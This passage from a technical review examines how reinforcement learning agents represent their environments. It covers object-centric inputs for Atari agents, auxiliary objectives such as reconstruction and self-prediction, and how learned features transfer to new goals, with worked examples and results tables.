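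3. **Subtracting the cheese.** They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze and subtracted the difference while the agent played. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect.

The channels therefore influence behaviour, mostly through the cheese's position. The 11% figure suggests that they also carry some other information, and they are not the only route by which the cheese affects behaviour. To measure how well edits could steer the agent, the researchers removed the cheese, picked a target square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to it. Editing channel 55 gave 0.647 and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695, but putting real cheese on the square worked better than either. It was hardest to steer the agent to squares far from the path to the top right corner.

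When this agent ran past the cheese, the fault was probably in how later layers weighed the cheese against the corner, because the middle of the network still registered where the cheese was. In CoinRun, by contrast, tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. A plausible reason for the difference is that this network's cheese had varied over 25 squares in training, so training favoured an encoder that tracked it. Networks trained with the cheese in a 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 region never pursued it outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. However, Mini and colleagues mainly studied one network and did not report whether those other networks had channels that tracked the cheese.

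### Giving the agent objects

If training on images does not reliably produce the right features, designers can supply them. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this for Atari in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with agents called SCoBots. In a SCoBot, an extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed functions then compute relations, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that people can read.

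The tree for Pong showed the shortcut discussed earlier. It chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99% correlated, and the paddle may be the more dependable cue because the ball flickers on screen. When the researchers hid the opponent, SCoBots failed as the pixel agents had, falling to the level of random play. The SCoBots' inputs included the ball's exact position, so they didn't fail for lack of information.

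Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again fixed the problem. The new agents could play Pong with or without a visible opponent. But this worked because a person had read the tree, recognised the mistake and knew that a player can do without the opponent's position. In other games, that person would have to know what to delete.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tried a lighter approach called OCCAM, which hides everything except the objects and passes the resulting image to an ordinary convolutional network. It has four versions. Object masks keep the objects' appearance, binary masks turn each object into a white box, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. The researchers trained agents on normal Pong and tested them zero-shot:

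| Input | Original | Opponent freezes | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 21.0 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Agents trained on the masked versions depended much less on the opponent, even though all of those versions still showed it. The list of properties, which gives the ball's position most explicitly, did worst. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters favour nearby things, and the ball is what touches the agent's paddle. They did not test that explanation separately, and some of the averages are uncertain because each input had three training runs. Still, the results suggest that how information is presented can determine which of two equally good cues an agent learns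 to use.

Masks can also remove something the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies along a river and must avoid its banks, which the masks hide. Agents with masks scored about 8,000 points in the original game, slightly more than the agent that saw the full image, because the river always follows the same course and they could learn it by playing. When the researchers straightened the river, agents with masks scored 2,700 to 2,950 points, while the agent with the full image still scored about 6,700. Like the robot that lost track of its room, the agents with masks lacked a detail they needed only after the change.

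### How far objects help on altered games

The 2025 HackAtari study ran zero-shot tests on SCoBots and on agents given two kinds of masked input or a list of object properties. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots' performance fell least, by about 20% overall and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues conclude that representing objects helps but is not enough.

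The resistance to colour changes is less impressive than it sounds, because the extractor in these experiments reads object positions from the game's memory instead of finding them in the image. The agent therefore receives the correct position of a recoloured ball, and the test can't show whether a vision system would still find it. In the SCoBots paper, Delfosse and colleagues partly addressed this by hiding 5% of objects at random and shifting the rest by a few pixels. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as before on eight of nine games. But these random errors are milder than those of a detector that consistently misses a recoloured object.

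If objects are supplied by hand, the designer still has to decide what the representation must contain, including what counts as an object, which properties to list and how to express them. The maze in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, is essential to the game but doesn't fit easily into a list of objects.

The choice of coordinates alone can make a large difference. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, describe each object by its position relative to an anchor, usually the player:

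relative position = object's position − anchor's position

Suppose a cauldron is five pixels to the right of the player. In screen coordinates, this scene produces different numbers on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response separately for each. In relative coordinates, it produces (5, 0) wherever the whole scene is shifted, so the agent doesn't have to learn that the shifted scenes are alike.

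The researchers trained the same kind of network separately with each set of coordinates on 13 Atari games. The human-normalised score was 1.10 with relative coordinates and 0.54 with screen coordinates, compared with 0.69 for an agent that learned from pixels. In zero-shot tests on altered games, the agent with relative coordinates lost 4% of its score, while the agent with screen coordinates lost 30%. The 4% is not directly comparable with the 20% for SCoBots, because the two studies measured losses differently and used different games. Even so, the result is strong evidence that many of the earlier failures came from how the inputs expressed position.

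The method still relies on human knowledge. Derstroff and colleagues took the objects from the game's memory and chose the anchor themselves, using the ball instead of a player in table football. In a simple game of tag, the gains depended on choosing an anchor that matters to the decision. Relative coordinates also discard the anchor's own position on the screen, which the agent can recover only if fixed objects serve as landmarks.

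### Learning the objects from images

Some systems learn to find objects without labels by dividing an image's features among "slots" that each represent one object. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested slots in world models that an agent uses to plan its actions. The models learned from recorded experience, and the agent planned towards a goal instead of following a policy trained on reward. The results are therefore evidence about what slots preserve, but not about whether an agent trained on reward would use them well.

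In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, planning was more successful when the encoder separated objects better. The correlation was 0.96 across versions of the encoder saved at different points in training, though the gains levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. In a second task, moving cubes, the gains levelled off early.

The researchers then changed the pushing task without retraining the models. The slot model performed best with new object appearances, but a model without slots did nearly as well when it used similar features from a large pretrained vision network. The performance of a model that had learned its features from scratch collapsed. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from pretraining on varied images rather than from dividing the scene into objects. All three models had difficulty with a new background colour.

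All three also failed when an object's shape changed. Shape affects how the block moves when the agent pushes it, so a model can represent the new shape correctly and still predict the wrong motion. For behaviour to carry over, the model must also have learned how shape affects contact, which requires training on objects of different shapes.

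## How do auxiliary objectives change what an agent represents?

Auxiliary objectives change what an encoder represents by training its features to predict something besides reward. Reconstructing the image favours whatever changes the most pixels, while predicting the agent's own next features favours whatever is easiest to forecast. The task may depend on something else. An auxiliary objective can therefore help an encoder represent an object it would ignore if trained on reward alone, but it can also make the encoder lose that object by using its capacity for other features.

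### How two losses train one encoder

For an agent with several auxiliary objectives, Echchahed and Castro write the combined loss as

L = L_RL + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

L_RL is the usual loss from reward, L₁ and L₂ are auxiliary losses, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each auxiliary loss counts. Each auxiliary loss has its own small network, or head, which makes a prediction from the features. The agent doesn't use these predictions to choose actions.

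With one auxiliary loss, a training step works as follows:

1. The value head and the auxiliary head both make predictions from the features x, and each prediction produces a loss.
2. Each loss adjusts the weights of its own head.
3. Both losses also pass a gradient back to the features, ∂L/∂x = ∂L_RL/∂x + λ ∂L_aux/∂x, and the encoder's weights change in line with the sum.

Suppose that for one feature the gradient is 0.3 from reward and −2 from the auxiliary loss. If the auxiliary loss has weight λ = 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.1, so training still lowers the feature, but only a third as strongly as reward alone would. With λ = 0.2, the sum is −0.1, and training raises the feature. Designers have to tune this weight, and Echchahed and Castro point out that no theory guarantees an auxiliary task will help with the main one.

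The auxiliary term matters most when rewards are rare. An agent that has never found a reward soon learns to predict a value of zero everywhere. That prediction is correct for everything it has experienced, so the reward gradient vanishes. The auxiliary loss can still train the encoder.

### Six common objectives

In the table, oₜ, xₜ, aₜ and rₜ are the observation, features, action and reward at time t. D, P, g, ρ and ψ are the heads. Training treats the term in brackets after sg (stop-gradient) as a constant.

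| Objective | Loss | What it trains the encoder to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖D(xₜ) − oₜ‖² | Whatever helps to redraw the image |
| Contrastive learning | −log [ exp s(x, x⁺) / (exp s(x, x⁺) + Σ exp s(x, xᵢ⁻)) ] | What related observations share and unrelated ones don't |
| Latent self-prediction | ‖P(xₜ, aₜ) − sg(xₜ₊₁)‖² | What helps to forecast the next features |
| Inverse dynamics | −log g(aₜ; xₜ, xₜ₊₁) | What the agent's actions change |
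| Reward prediction | (ρ(xₜ, aₜ) − rₜ)² | What signals an immediate reward |
| Successor features | ‖ψ(xₜ) − sg(xₜ + γψ(xₜ₊₁))‖² | What helps to forecast the features of later states |

**Reconstruction** works badly when irrelevant details fill most of the image, because the encoder has to store them. Some versions predict the next image instead of reconstructing the current one, which can change what the encoder keeps.

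**Contrastive learning** compares an observation's features with those of a related observation and several unrelated ones. If the similarity is 2 for the related observation and 0 for each of three unrelated ones, the loss is −log(e² / (e² + 3)) = 0.34. If all four were equally similar, the loss would be 1.39. The related observation can be an altered copy of the same image or a frame from a nearby moment, and this choice determines what the encoder discards. Pairing images with recoloured copies trains it to ignore colour, which helps with a new background but not if colour marks the goal.

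An **inverse dynamics** objective trains the agent to predict which action led from one observation to the next. This favours the parts of the scene that the agent controls, such as its own body. A stationary coin doesn't help with this prediction if the agent's movement already reveals the action.

**Reward prediction** is the most closely tied to the task, but it gives little guidance when rewards are rare.

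**Successor features**, written ψ, predict the discounted sum of the features the agent will encounter if it follows its current policy. Peter Dayan introduced the underlying idea in 1993. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = x · w, where x is the features and w is their weights, then the value of a state is ψ · w. Suppose two features record whether the agent is at an apple and whether it is at the exit, and ψ is (0.5, 0.8) in the current state. The state is worth 0.5 if only apples earn a reward, so that w = (1, 0), and 0.8 if only the exit does, so that w = (0, 1). A new goal therefore changes only w, but ψ still describes the old policy, which may rarely visit the new goal.

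None of these losses can separate two things that always occur together in training. In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of every training level. A decoder can reconstruct both the coin and the end wall from features that mark where the level ends, and a reward predictor can use the same features. Adding either loss would not force the encoder to represent the coin separately from the end of the level.

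### UNREAL, the 2016 agent behind current practice

Current practice largely goes back to UNREAL, an agent that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) presented in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. They started from A3C with a memory and added three tasks:

- **Pixel control.** The researchers divided the centre of the image into 400 small cells. For each cell, the agent learned which actions would change its pixels most over time. It never acted on these lessons, but learning them shaped the encoder.
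- **Reward prediction.** From three recent frames, the agent predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Because rewards were rare, the researchers picked examples so that half of them ended in a reward.
- **Value replay.** The agent stored its latest 2,000 steps and used them for extra training of its value estimate.

The combined loss was

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_PC + λ_RP L_RP,

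where the sum runs over the cells. The weights for value replay and reward prediction were 1, and the weight for pixel control was between 0.01 and 0.1 in the study's main tests.

Those tests used 13 levels of Labyrinth, a 3D game with mazes, fruit gathering and laser tag. UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C without the extra tasks. The median more than doubled, from 45% to 92%, though the paper mistakenly says this of the mean. UNREAL also reached A3C's best score about ten times faster. These figures are averages of the best three runs from a search over training settings, so a typical run did worse.

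All of these scores measure learning on the training tasks. Some levels generated a new maze for every episode, but always in the same way, and no separate test changed the goal, objects or layout. The gain may not come entirely from better features, since value replay also gives the value estimate more training.

Jaderberg and colleagues also compared pixel control with reconstruction on three maze levels, after tuning the settings separately for each method. The agent with a reconstruction loss learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and pixel control, in which the agent learns to control those changes, worked best. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that reconstruction put too much emphasis on irrelevant scenery because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

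### Why self-prediction does not collapse

In latent self-prediction, the encoder can reduce the loss to zero by producing the same features for every observation. The predictor is then always right, but the features contain no information. Value learning doesn't have this problem, because value estimates have to match actual rewards.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains how two precautions prevent this collapse. The stop-gradient keeps training from reducing the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Training the predictor much faster than the encoder keeps the predictor close to the best one for the current features.

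The argument is short in a linear model. Write each state as a vector s with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, and the next state as s′. The features are Φᵀs, and the prediction error is e = PᵀΦᵀs − Φᵀs′. Then:

1. When P is the best predictor, its errors are uncorrelated with the features: Φᵀ E[s eᵀ] = 0.
2. With the stop-gradient, the encoder changes in the direction −E[s eᵀ] Pᵀ.
3. Multiplying this change by Φᵀ gives zero, by step 1. It follows that ΦᵀΦ stays constant throughout training.

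For a single feature, ΦᵀΦ is the squared length of the list of values it takes across all states. Each update is at right angles to that list, so it changes the list's direction but not its length. With several features, the angles between the lists also stay the same, so features that start out different can't become identical. One feature could still become constant across states, but if the features start at right angles to each other, the others can't also become constant.

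The proof assumes infinitely small training steps. In simulations of 100 random environments, removing either precaution made two initially different features become more similar. With larger steps, Tang and colleagues found that the features partly collapsed even with both precautions, although they still captured useful information. Practical systems also handle the target in different ways. For example, in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), the target features come from a second encoder, whose weights receive no gradient and are instead a moving average of the main encoder's weights.

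### Self-prediction favours slow patterns

Features can avoid collapse and still not be useful. Their content depends on the transition matrix T, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. An eigenvector of T assigns a value to each state such that the expected value after one step is the current value multiplied by a constant μ, the eigenvalue. If μ is close to 1, the value changes slowly and is easy to predict.

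The robot with two rooms and six cells illustrates this. Suppose it rests half the time and otherwise moves left or right at random, staying put if it hits an end wall, and that its episodes never end. Apart from a constant, the slowest pattern across the six cells is

0.97, 0.71, 0.26, −0.26, −0.71, −0.97.

In the first cell, the robot stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise moves to the second cell, so the average next value is 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.71 = 0.90. This is 0.93 times the current value, and the ratio is the same in every cell.

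Tang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training never lowers the quantity

f(Φ) = Tr[ (ΦᵀTΦ)ᵀ(ΦᵀTΦ) ],

which for a set of eigenvectors is the sum of μ². It is highest when the features span the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign. With two features, the robot's encoder would therefore do best to keep the constant and the pattern above. That pattern gives the cells on either side of the door different values, so it records which room the robot is in. The robot doesn't need this to find a charger, but it does to fetch the parcel.

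The proof assumes that all states are equally common, that the features start at right angles and with equal length, and that T is symmetric, meaning that each move is as likely as its reverse. The last assumption is false in many games, where a player who falls off a ledge can't return the same way. Training can also get stuck before f reaches its maximum. Tang and colleagues found that f barely rose in a three-state environment where T was not symmetric. They fixed this by learning a second set of features that predicts backwards in time. Because T depends on the policy, an agent that settles into a few routes will learn features that describe those routes.

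The same matrix shapes features when an agent learns values. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, show that the value error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ shrinks in proportion to exp(−(1 − γμ)t). For the robot with discount γ = 0.9, the rate is 0.16 for the slow pattern and 0.94 for the fastest one. Errors in fast patterns disappear first, so the remaining error is mostly in slow patterns. An agent can therefore pick up the structure of its environment by learning values, even if it never receives a reward.

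Lyle and Rowland then analysed an encoder shared by many auxiliary value heads. The features again lined up with the slow patterns, but without any reward they also shrank towards zero. Training the heads to predict returns for randomly generated rewards prevented this. It also helped in Atari games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, although learning was unstable in Seaquest. The analysis assumes that the heads' weights stay fixed. When the researchers also trained those weights in a small four-room maze, one feature first resembled a slow pattern but later settled on one that alternates rapidly between neighbouring cells.

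### Self-prediction works better beside the reward loss

Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, explain why the better choice between reconstruction (here, predicting the next observation) and self-prediction can depend on whether reward also trains the encoder. Their model assumes a linear network, a fixed policy, a finite set of states sampled equally often, and a predictor that learns much faster than the encoder.

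Without the reward loss, self-prediction tends towards eigenvectors of the transition matrix, while reconstruction learns its leading singular vectors, which give the closest approximation to the matrix for a given number of features. The two sets coincide if the matrix is symmetric. If it isn't, earlier work shows that singular vectors are the best choice when the reward is unknown. Reconstruction should therefore produce better features than self-prediction when no other loss trains the encoder.

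Adding the reward loss can reverse the ranking. Suppose the reward is a combination of a few eigenvectors, and the encoder has room for all of them. An encoder that keeps exactly those eigenvectors allows a perfect value estimate. It is also a stationary point for self-prediction, as is an encoder that keeps any other set of eigenvectors, not just the slowest. Both gradients are zero, so neither loss moves the encoder away from it.

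Reconstruction lacks this flexibility because its loss stops changing the features only when they span the leading singular vectors. If some of the eigenvectors that make up the reward lie outside that span, training on the combined loss settles on a compromise with a worse value estimate than it could have reached. However, for self-prediction, Voelcker and colleagues showed only that a good solution exists, not that training with both losses finds it.

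They tested these predictions with DQN agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using 30 runs per method. The results partly agreed with the theory:

- As an addition to the reward loss, self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five games.
- When the auxiliary loss alone trained the encoder, reconstruction did much better. Self-prediction learned no relevant features in several games.
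- In Seaquest, which has the rarest rewards of the five, reconstruction worked much better alone than beside the reward loss.
- The theory also predicted that scrambling the observations would hurt self-prediction less than reconstruction. Scrambling badly hurt every method, and self-prediction recovered more of its original score in only two games.

These scores again came from the training games. Voelcker and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found little benefit from self-prediction on more complex images, so the ranking may not hold far beyond small games.

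### A worked example with one feature

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, the position of a ball and the brightness of the background, both measured from their averages. The ball's position has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.9, so the best forecast of its next position is 0.9 times its current one. The brightness is noise with a variance of 9 and an autocorrelation of 0. Reward depends only on the ball, and the encoder can represent only one feature.

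If an encoder can keep only the ball or the background, training it to minimize reconstruction error favors the background. The average squared error is 1 when it keeps the background, compared with 9 when it keeps the ball and the decoder can't redraw the background.

For self-prediction, the comparison has to use features of equal variance, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the error just by shrinking the feature. When both variances are 1, the error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for the ball and 1 for the noise, which is unpredictable, so self-prediction keeps the ball.

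The next example replaces the noise with a slowly drifting cloud that also has a variance of 9 but has an autocorrelation of 0.99. The table shows the error for each combination, including the version of reconstruction that predicts the next image.

| Background | Feature kept | Redraw current image | Predict next image | Predict next feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Ball | 9 | **9.19** | **0.19** |
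| Random noise | Background | **1** | 10 | 1 |
| Drifting cloud | Ball | 9 | 9.19 | 0.19 |
| Drifting cloud | Background | **1** | **1.18** | **0.02** |

Bold marks the lower error in each pair. When the background is noise, predicting the next image favours the ball, so the failure there comes from redrawing the current image rather than from using pixels. When the background is the cloud, all three losses favour the background. Self-prediction fails because the cloud is even easier to predict than the ball.

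A reward loss can make the encoder keep the ball if the auxiliary weight λ is small enough. Suppose the value error is 0 when the encoder keeps the ball and 1 when it keeps the background. With reconstruction of the current image, the total loss is 9λ for keeping the ball and 1 + λ for keeping the background, so keeping the background gives the lower total once λ exceeds 0.125. With self-prediction, keeping the cloud gives a lower total than keeping the ball only once λ exceeds about 5.9, and keeping the noise never does. These thresholds are a rough guide, because the two losses use different units and training with a stop-gradient doesn't simply minimise the total.

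An encoder with two features could keep both the ball and the background. Real encoders have many more features, but real images also contain many more things that change. Voelcker and colleagues prove a version of the cloud result for any number of features. If a distractor evolves independently of the task and has enough eigenvalues larger than the task's own, the leading features all describe the distractor. The best estimate of the reward from those features is then the average reward.

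Their experiments are consistent with this. When they added random noise to the MinAtar observations, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. They also tried replacing the noise with two copies of Freeway, played at random, whose moving cars are a structured distractor much like the cloud. No method then had a clear advantage, and in several games most of the agents learned nothing.

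### Designs from 2026

One current approach is to combine the two kinds of prediction. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, do this in a method called OG-SPR, which learns to control simulated robots from images. Its loss is

L = L_value + 0.1 L_next image + 1.0 L_short-term value + 5.0 L_self-prediction.

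The short-term value is the discounted reward over the next few steps. OG-SPR also has two adapters for self-prediction, which are small linear layers that translate between the shared features and the features it predicts. The researchers tested OG-SPR on 28 tasks, with 500,000 steps of training and five runs per task. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| OG-SPR | 626 |
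| Without next-image prediction | 615 |
| Without short-term value prediction | 613 |
| Without self-prediction | 608 |
| All three objectives, but no adapters | 597 |
| Earlier method based on next-image prediction | 607 |
| Earlier method based on self-prediction | 599 |

Simply adding the losses was no better than the earlier methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that self-prediction constrains the shared features too tightly unless adapters separate the two. OG-SPR's average gain is small, but its gain on the hardest tasks is much larger. After 2 million steps, it scored 316 at making a humanoid robot walk, while no other method scored above 54. On Atari games with little training, OG-SPR's mean human-normalised score was 0.81, below the 0.90 and 0.93 of the two earlier methods.

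Liu and colleagues also froze the trained networks and fitted linear predictors from their features to the robot's physical state, such as its joint positions. Agents trained with self-prediction but without next-image prediction tended to have features that better predicted the current state. Agents trained with only next-image prediction usually had features that better predicted the next state. The full method was close to the better variant on the current state and often fell between the two on the next state. This is more direct evidence than game scores that the two objectives lead agents to represent different information.

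Another approach is to replace reconstruction. The DreamerV3 agent learns a world model partly by reconstructing images, and trains its policy on experience the model generates. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed the reconstruction loss and trained the model to predict the features of the next image instead. Following the analysis by Tang and colleagues, they gave the predictor a higher learning rate than the encoder.

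On Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% and DreamerV3 scored 14.5%, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Without the new loss, Dreamer-CDP's score fell to 3.2%, so the agent needs something in place of reconstruction. Two earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction scored 7.3% and 4.7%. Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 against 11.7), so it matches reconstruction on one measure in one environment. Reward also shaped its features, since the score dropped to 12.7% when the researchers stopped the reward predictor from training the rest of the model.

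Neither study changed the tasks after training, so these gains are in learning speed and final skill. They also depend on the rest of the agent. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) added an auxiliary task to an agent that already had several recent improvements to value learning. The task made only a small difference, though a larger one when each update used fewer samples. Normalisation inside the network and a different form of value loss had a stronger effect.

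## Do auxiliary objectives help an agent learn a new goal in the same place?

Auxiliary objectives can help an agent learn a new goal in a familiar place, but the gain depends on the objective, the network and how far the goal has moved. In the largest test, many agents that reused their old features learned nearby goals faster than agents that started from scratch, but learned distant goals more slowly. Changing how the units in one layer work helped more than any auxiliary objective. Most of this evidence comes from agents that trained further on the new goal, not from zero-shot tests.

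### One maze with 173 goals

Wang and colleagues used the hidden-goal maze described earlier, in which any of 173 cells can be the goal. They first trained a DQN agent to reach one goal, with either one auxiliary objective or none. Training continued until the agent had finished 100 episodes in a row within 100 moves each. They then froze its encoder and trained a new value head for each of the 173 goals, including the original, without any auxiliary objective. They compared each result with learning from scratch.

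The researchers tested 30 kinds of agent, which differed in their auxiliary objective and in the last layer of the encoder. Five runs of each gave 150 encoders and 25,950 combinations of encoder and goal.

The score was the sum of the agent's average returns, recorded every 10,000 steps. Suppose one agent earns nothing at the first two of ten checkpoints and 0.9 at each of the rest, while another earns nothing at the first four and 0.9 after that. Their totals are 7.2 and 5.4, although they perform equally well by the end. An agent can therefore score higher just by learning sooner.

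Wang and colleagues also ranked the goals by how closely the best routes to each one matched the best routes to the original goal. Goals further away generally ranked as less similar.

### Results for each objective

Each encoder's last layer used either ReLUs or fuzzy tiling activations. A ReLU, the standard choice, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A fuzzy tiling activation produces sparse features, meaning that most of them are zero at any moment.

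| Auxiliary objective | With ReLU units | With sparse units |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slower than scratch | Faster than scratch |
| Reconstruction | Generally not useful | Generally not useful |
| Reward prediction | Generally not useful | Generally not useful |
| Predicting the next features | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| Predicting the agent's coordinates | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
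| Successor features | Among the worst | The best |
| Practising five other goals | The best | Harmful |
| Contrastive learning on shifted images | Good, but no better than the best | Good, but no better than the best |

Transfer depended on how similar the new goal was to the original, which the averages don't show. Many encoders with ReLU units did very well on dozens of the most similar goals, even better than those with sparse units. On less similar goals, they did much worse than learning from scratch and nearly as badly as a value head given the raw image without an encoder. Some auxiliary objectives raised the average for ReLU units, but none made their features transfer to the less similar goals.

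For ReLU units, the most successful auxiliary objective also gave the agent the most information about future tasks. Extra heads learned the values of imaginary goals in the four corners and the centre of the maze, while the agent still pursued the original goal. This is close to training on several goals at once. The designer must know that future tasks will be goals in the same maze and be able to work out the reward for each imaginary goal.

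The poor result for reconstruction is harder to interpret. The image has no irrelevant scenery that changes, so that can't be the cause. The reconstruction loss had a weight of 0.0001, compared with 1 for the practice goals. These weights aren't directly comparable because the two losses are on different scales, but reconstruction may have had too little influence on the encoder for a fair test.

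Data augmentation alone could account for the contrastive method's gain in this maze. The method also shifted the training images at random, and ReLU agents trained on shifted images without the contrastive loss did about as well.

All of these results used a value head with two hidden layers. When the head could only take a weighted sum of the features, no pretrained encoder, with or without an auxiliary objective, beat learning from scratch. The frozen features held reusable information, but a new head needed hidden layers to extract it.

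### Why sparse units might help

A sparse unit sorts its input into bins. In these experiments, 20 bins covered the range from −2 to 2. An input of 0.33 fully activates the bin from 0.2 to 0.4, partly activates its neighbours, and leaves most of the others at zero. The encoder's last layer computed 32 numbers with or without binning, but binning turned them into 640 features.

This can limit how much learning in one place disturbs what the agent knows about another. With a linear value estimate, correcting an error δ in state s₁ with learning rate α changes the estimate in s₂ by

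αδ x(s₁) · x(s₂),

where x(s) is the list of features in state s. If no feature is active in both states, the product is zero and the estimate for s₂ stays as it was. If both states activate many of the same features, a correction near the new goal also changes estimates on the far side of the maze. The value heads in the main experiments weren't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.

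The larger number of features doesn't explain the result by itself. Agents with 640 ReLU features did somewhat better than those with 32 but showed the same drop on less similar goals.

### Six properties of the features

To find out what good encoders had in common, Wang and colleagues measured six properties on 1,000 moves by a randomly acting agent.

| Property | How it is calculated | Level in the best encoders |
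|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | 1 − L / (largest L), where L is the average difference in value per unit of distance between features | High |
| Dynamics awareness | (D − N) / D, where D is the average feature distance to a random state and N the distance to the next state | Medium to high |
| Diversity | 1 minus the average ratio of value distance to feature distance, with both scaled by their maximum and the ratio capped at 1 | Medium to high |
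| Orthogonality | 1 minus the average absolute cosine similarity between the features of two states | Medium |
| Sparsity | Average share of features equal to zero | Medium |
| Non-interference | 1 − I / (largest I), where I measures how much updates increase errors across states | No level stood out |

Low diversity can cause the same problem as in the example of the robot that lost track of its room. Two cells on opposite sides of the old goal, each six moves away, have the same value, so an encoder with low diversity gives them nearly the same features. If the goal then moves towards one of them, it will be hard to train a new head to predict different values for the two cells.

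The researchers then repeated the measurements on Atari with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames in the default modes of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, froze its convolutional layers, and trained new layers on top of them for 10 million frames in other modes. The frozen features generally beat learning from scratch, even in Freeway modes with trucks and heavier, faster traffic, while frozen random features were mostly useless.

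Rainbow's features also had high complexity reduction and medium diversity, but their dynamics awareness was medium to low, and in two of the three games it had fallen during training. Transfer therefore does not always require high dynamics awareness. The game modes changed objects and speeds rather than moving a goal, so this experiment is a better test of the measurements than of goal transfer.

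### Does a good property cause good transfer?

The maze results are correlations, and the type of unit could explain many of them. Every encoder with sparse units had higher complexity reduction and diversity than every encoder with ReLU units. Encoders with sparse units also transferred better. So these two properties would correlate with good transfer across all the encoders even if something else about sparse units caused the benefit.

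The results are mixed when each type of unit is examined separately. Among ReLU encoders, transfer was clearly worse when the two properties were low, but the three best sparse encoders had some of the lowest complexity reduction, diversity and sparsity. Perhaps a middle level is best, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or perhaps the properties only accompany whatever improves transfer. The two properties also rise and fall together, so their effects can't be separated in these data. Wang and colleagues warn against treating medium orthogonality as a target.

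A better test would change one property of the agent and keep the rest fixed. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that receive the goal as part of their input. The agents learned from recorded data to steer simulated bodies through mazes to many different goals, observing coordinates and joint positions rather than images. The researchers described each goal by its exact walking distance from up to 256 landmarks, then added increasing amounts of noise to those distances.

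The quality of the goal description made little difference. In a large maze, the agent succeeded 30% of the time with exact distances and 32% with distances it had learned. The strongest noise on distant goals made the description rank them roughly in reverse order, but success fell by only about 5 or 6 percentage points with either of two learning algorithms. These drops could be due to chance. However, with five to eight runs per setting, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and exact distances did help in two of nine comparisons.

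Changing how the input describes the agent's position had a much larger effect. Adding 256 numbers to the input, the sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates at fixed random frequencies, raised one algorithm's success in the large maze from 32% to 84%. These numbers contain no information about walls or distances, but they give the network very different inputs for nearby positions. Sparse units also spread similar inputs over different features, so the two results may have a common cause, though no experiment has tested that.

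### Predicting further ahead

In the maze used by Wang and colleagues, it was unclear whether predicting the next features helped. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) examined how far ahead an agent should predict. The agent searched an 8 by 8 grid for a hidden reward. Its auxiliary objective was to predict a discounted sum of its own future features, while a contrastive term kept the features of random pairs of states apart.

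The discount γ in this objective sets how far ahead the agent predicts. At γ = 0, it predicts only the next step. The weights on future steps add up to 2 at γ = 0.5 and 5 at γ = 0.8, so distant steps matter more as γ rises. After the agent had learned one goal, the researchers froze the encoder, moved the goal, and continued to train the existing value head.

Agents that predicted further ahead learned the new goal faster, although all of them had learned the first goal quickly. Predicting more than one step ahead seemed to be enough to help, and it helped more when the encoder had more features. One-step prediction probably does worse because, although it keeps neighbouring cells close together in the features, it can distort the overall map and put distant places near each other. Longer horizons separated the corners of the grid better. All the agents had the predictive objective, so this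 comparison doesn't show how much prediction helps compared with no auxiliary objective.

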